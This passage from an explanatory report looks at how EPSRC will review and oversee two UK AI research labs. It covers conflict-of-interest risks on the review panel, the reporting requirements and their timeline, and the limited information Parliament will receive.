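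EPSRC may find it hard to fail either lab. The monthly meetings to develop each lab's plans should reveal problems early, but they also mean EPSRC is judging proposals it helped to shape. One of its directors has also praised BOLD in public.

An independent panel is some protection against this, though it won't be easy to assemble. The two labs include five of Britain's leading universities for AI, and anyone who works at one could have a conflict of interest. EPSRC will probably need panellists from other British universities, industry or abroad.

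Ministers have also made a failed review more awkward by saying little about the possibility. In their June press release, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, they promised up to £60 million over six years and did not mention the review. Anyone who read only the press release would see a failed review as a cut, although EPSRC had never committed the rest of the money.

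### Reporting after a pass

A lab that passes still has to account for the money. EPSRC planned to settle the exact requirements when it made the awards, but it listed the main ones in the call:

- updates every six months on results and their effects
- annual reports on progress, finances and future plans
- quarterly meetings of an independent advisory board
- reviews, probably after three and five years
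- a final report.

Over six years, that means about 12 updates, six annual reports and 24 board meetings. The lab must also enter its papers, patents and new companies in Researchfish, an online system for recording what research grants produce, and report separately on its doctoral students. This is a lot of paperwork, but EPSRC asked for a management team that could handle it.

Frequent reporting could discourage the risky work that EPSRC wants. A team that spends a year showing that a promising idea fails may have learned something important, but will have less to report than one that publishes four safe papers. EPSRC could reduce this problem by asking the labs to report which ideas they abandoned and why.

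If EPSRC counts from the start of the initial grant, the later reviews would fall around mid-2029 and mid-2031. By 2029, the labs should have research results to judge. The 2031 review would come about a year before the money runs out, which is late to change a lab's direction but a sensible time to decide whether to fund it again. EPSRC did not say in the call whether a lab could lose funding after a poor result at either review.

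Parliament will receive much less detail. When asked in March how the government would measure progress on UKRI's AI strategy, Kanishka Narayan listed a published delivery plan, a quarterly scorecard and an annual review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The measures would include contributions to economic growth, which fundamental research may not affect for many years. MPs would get updates from UKRI's annual report, which covers the whole organisation, and from answers to written questions. EPSRC has not promised to publish the labs' own reports, so MPs may have to ask how SOFAIR is doing.
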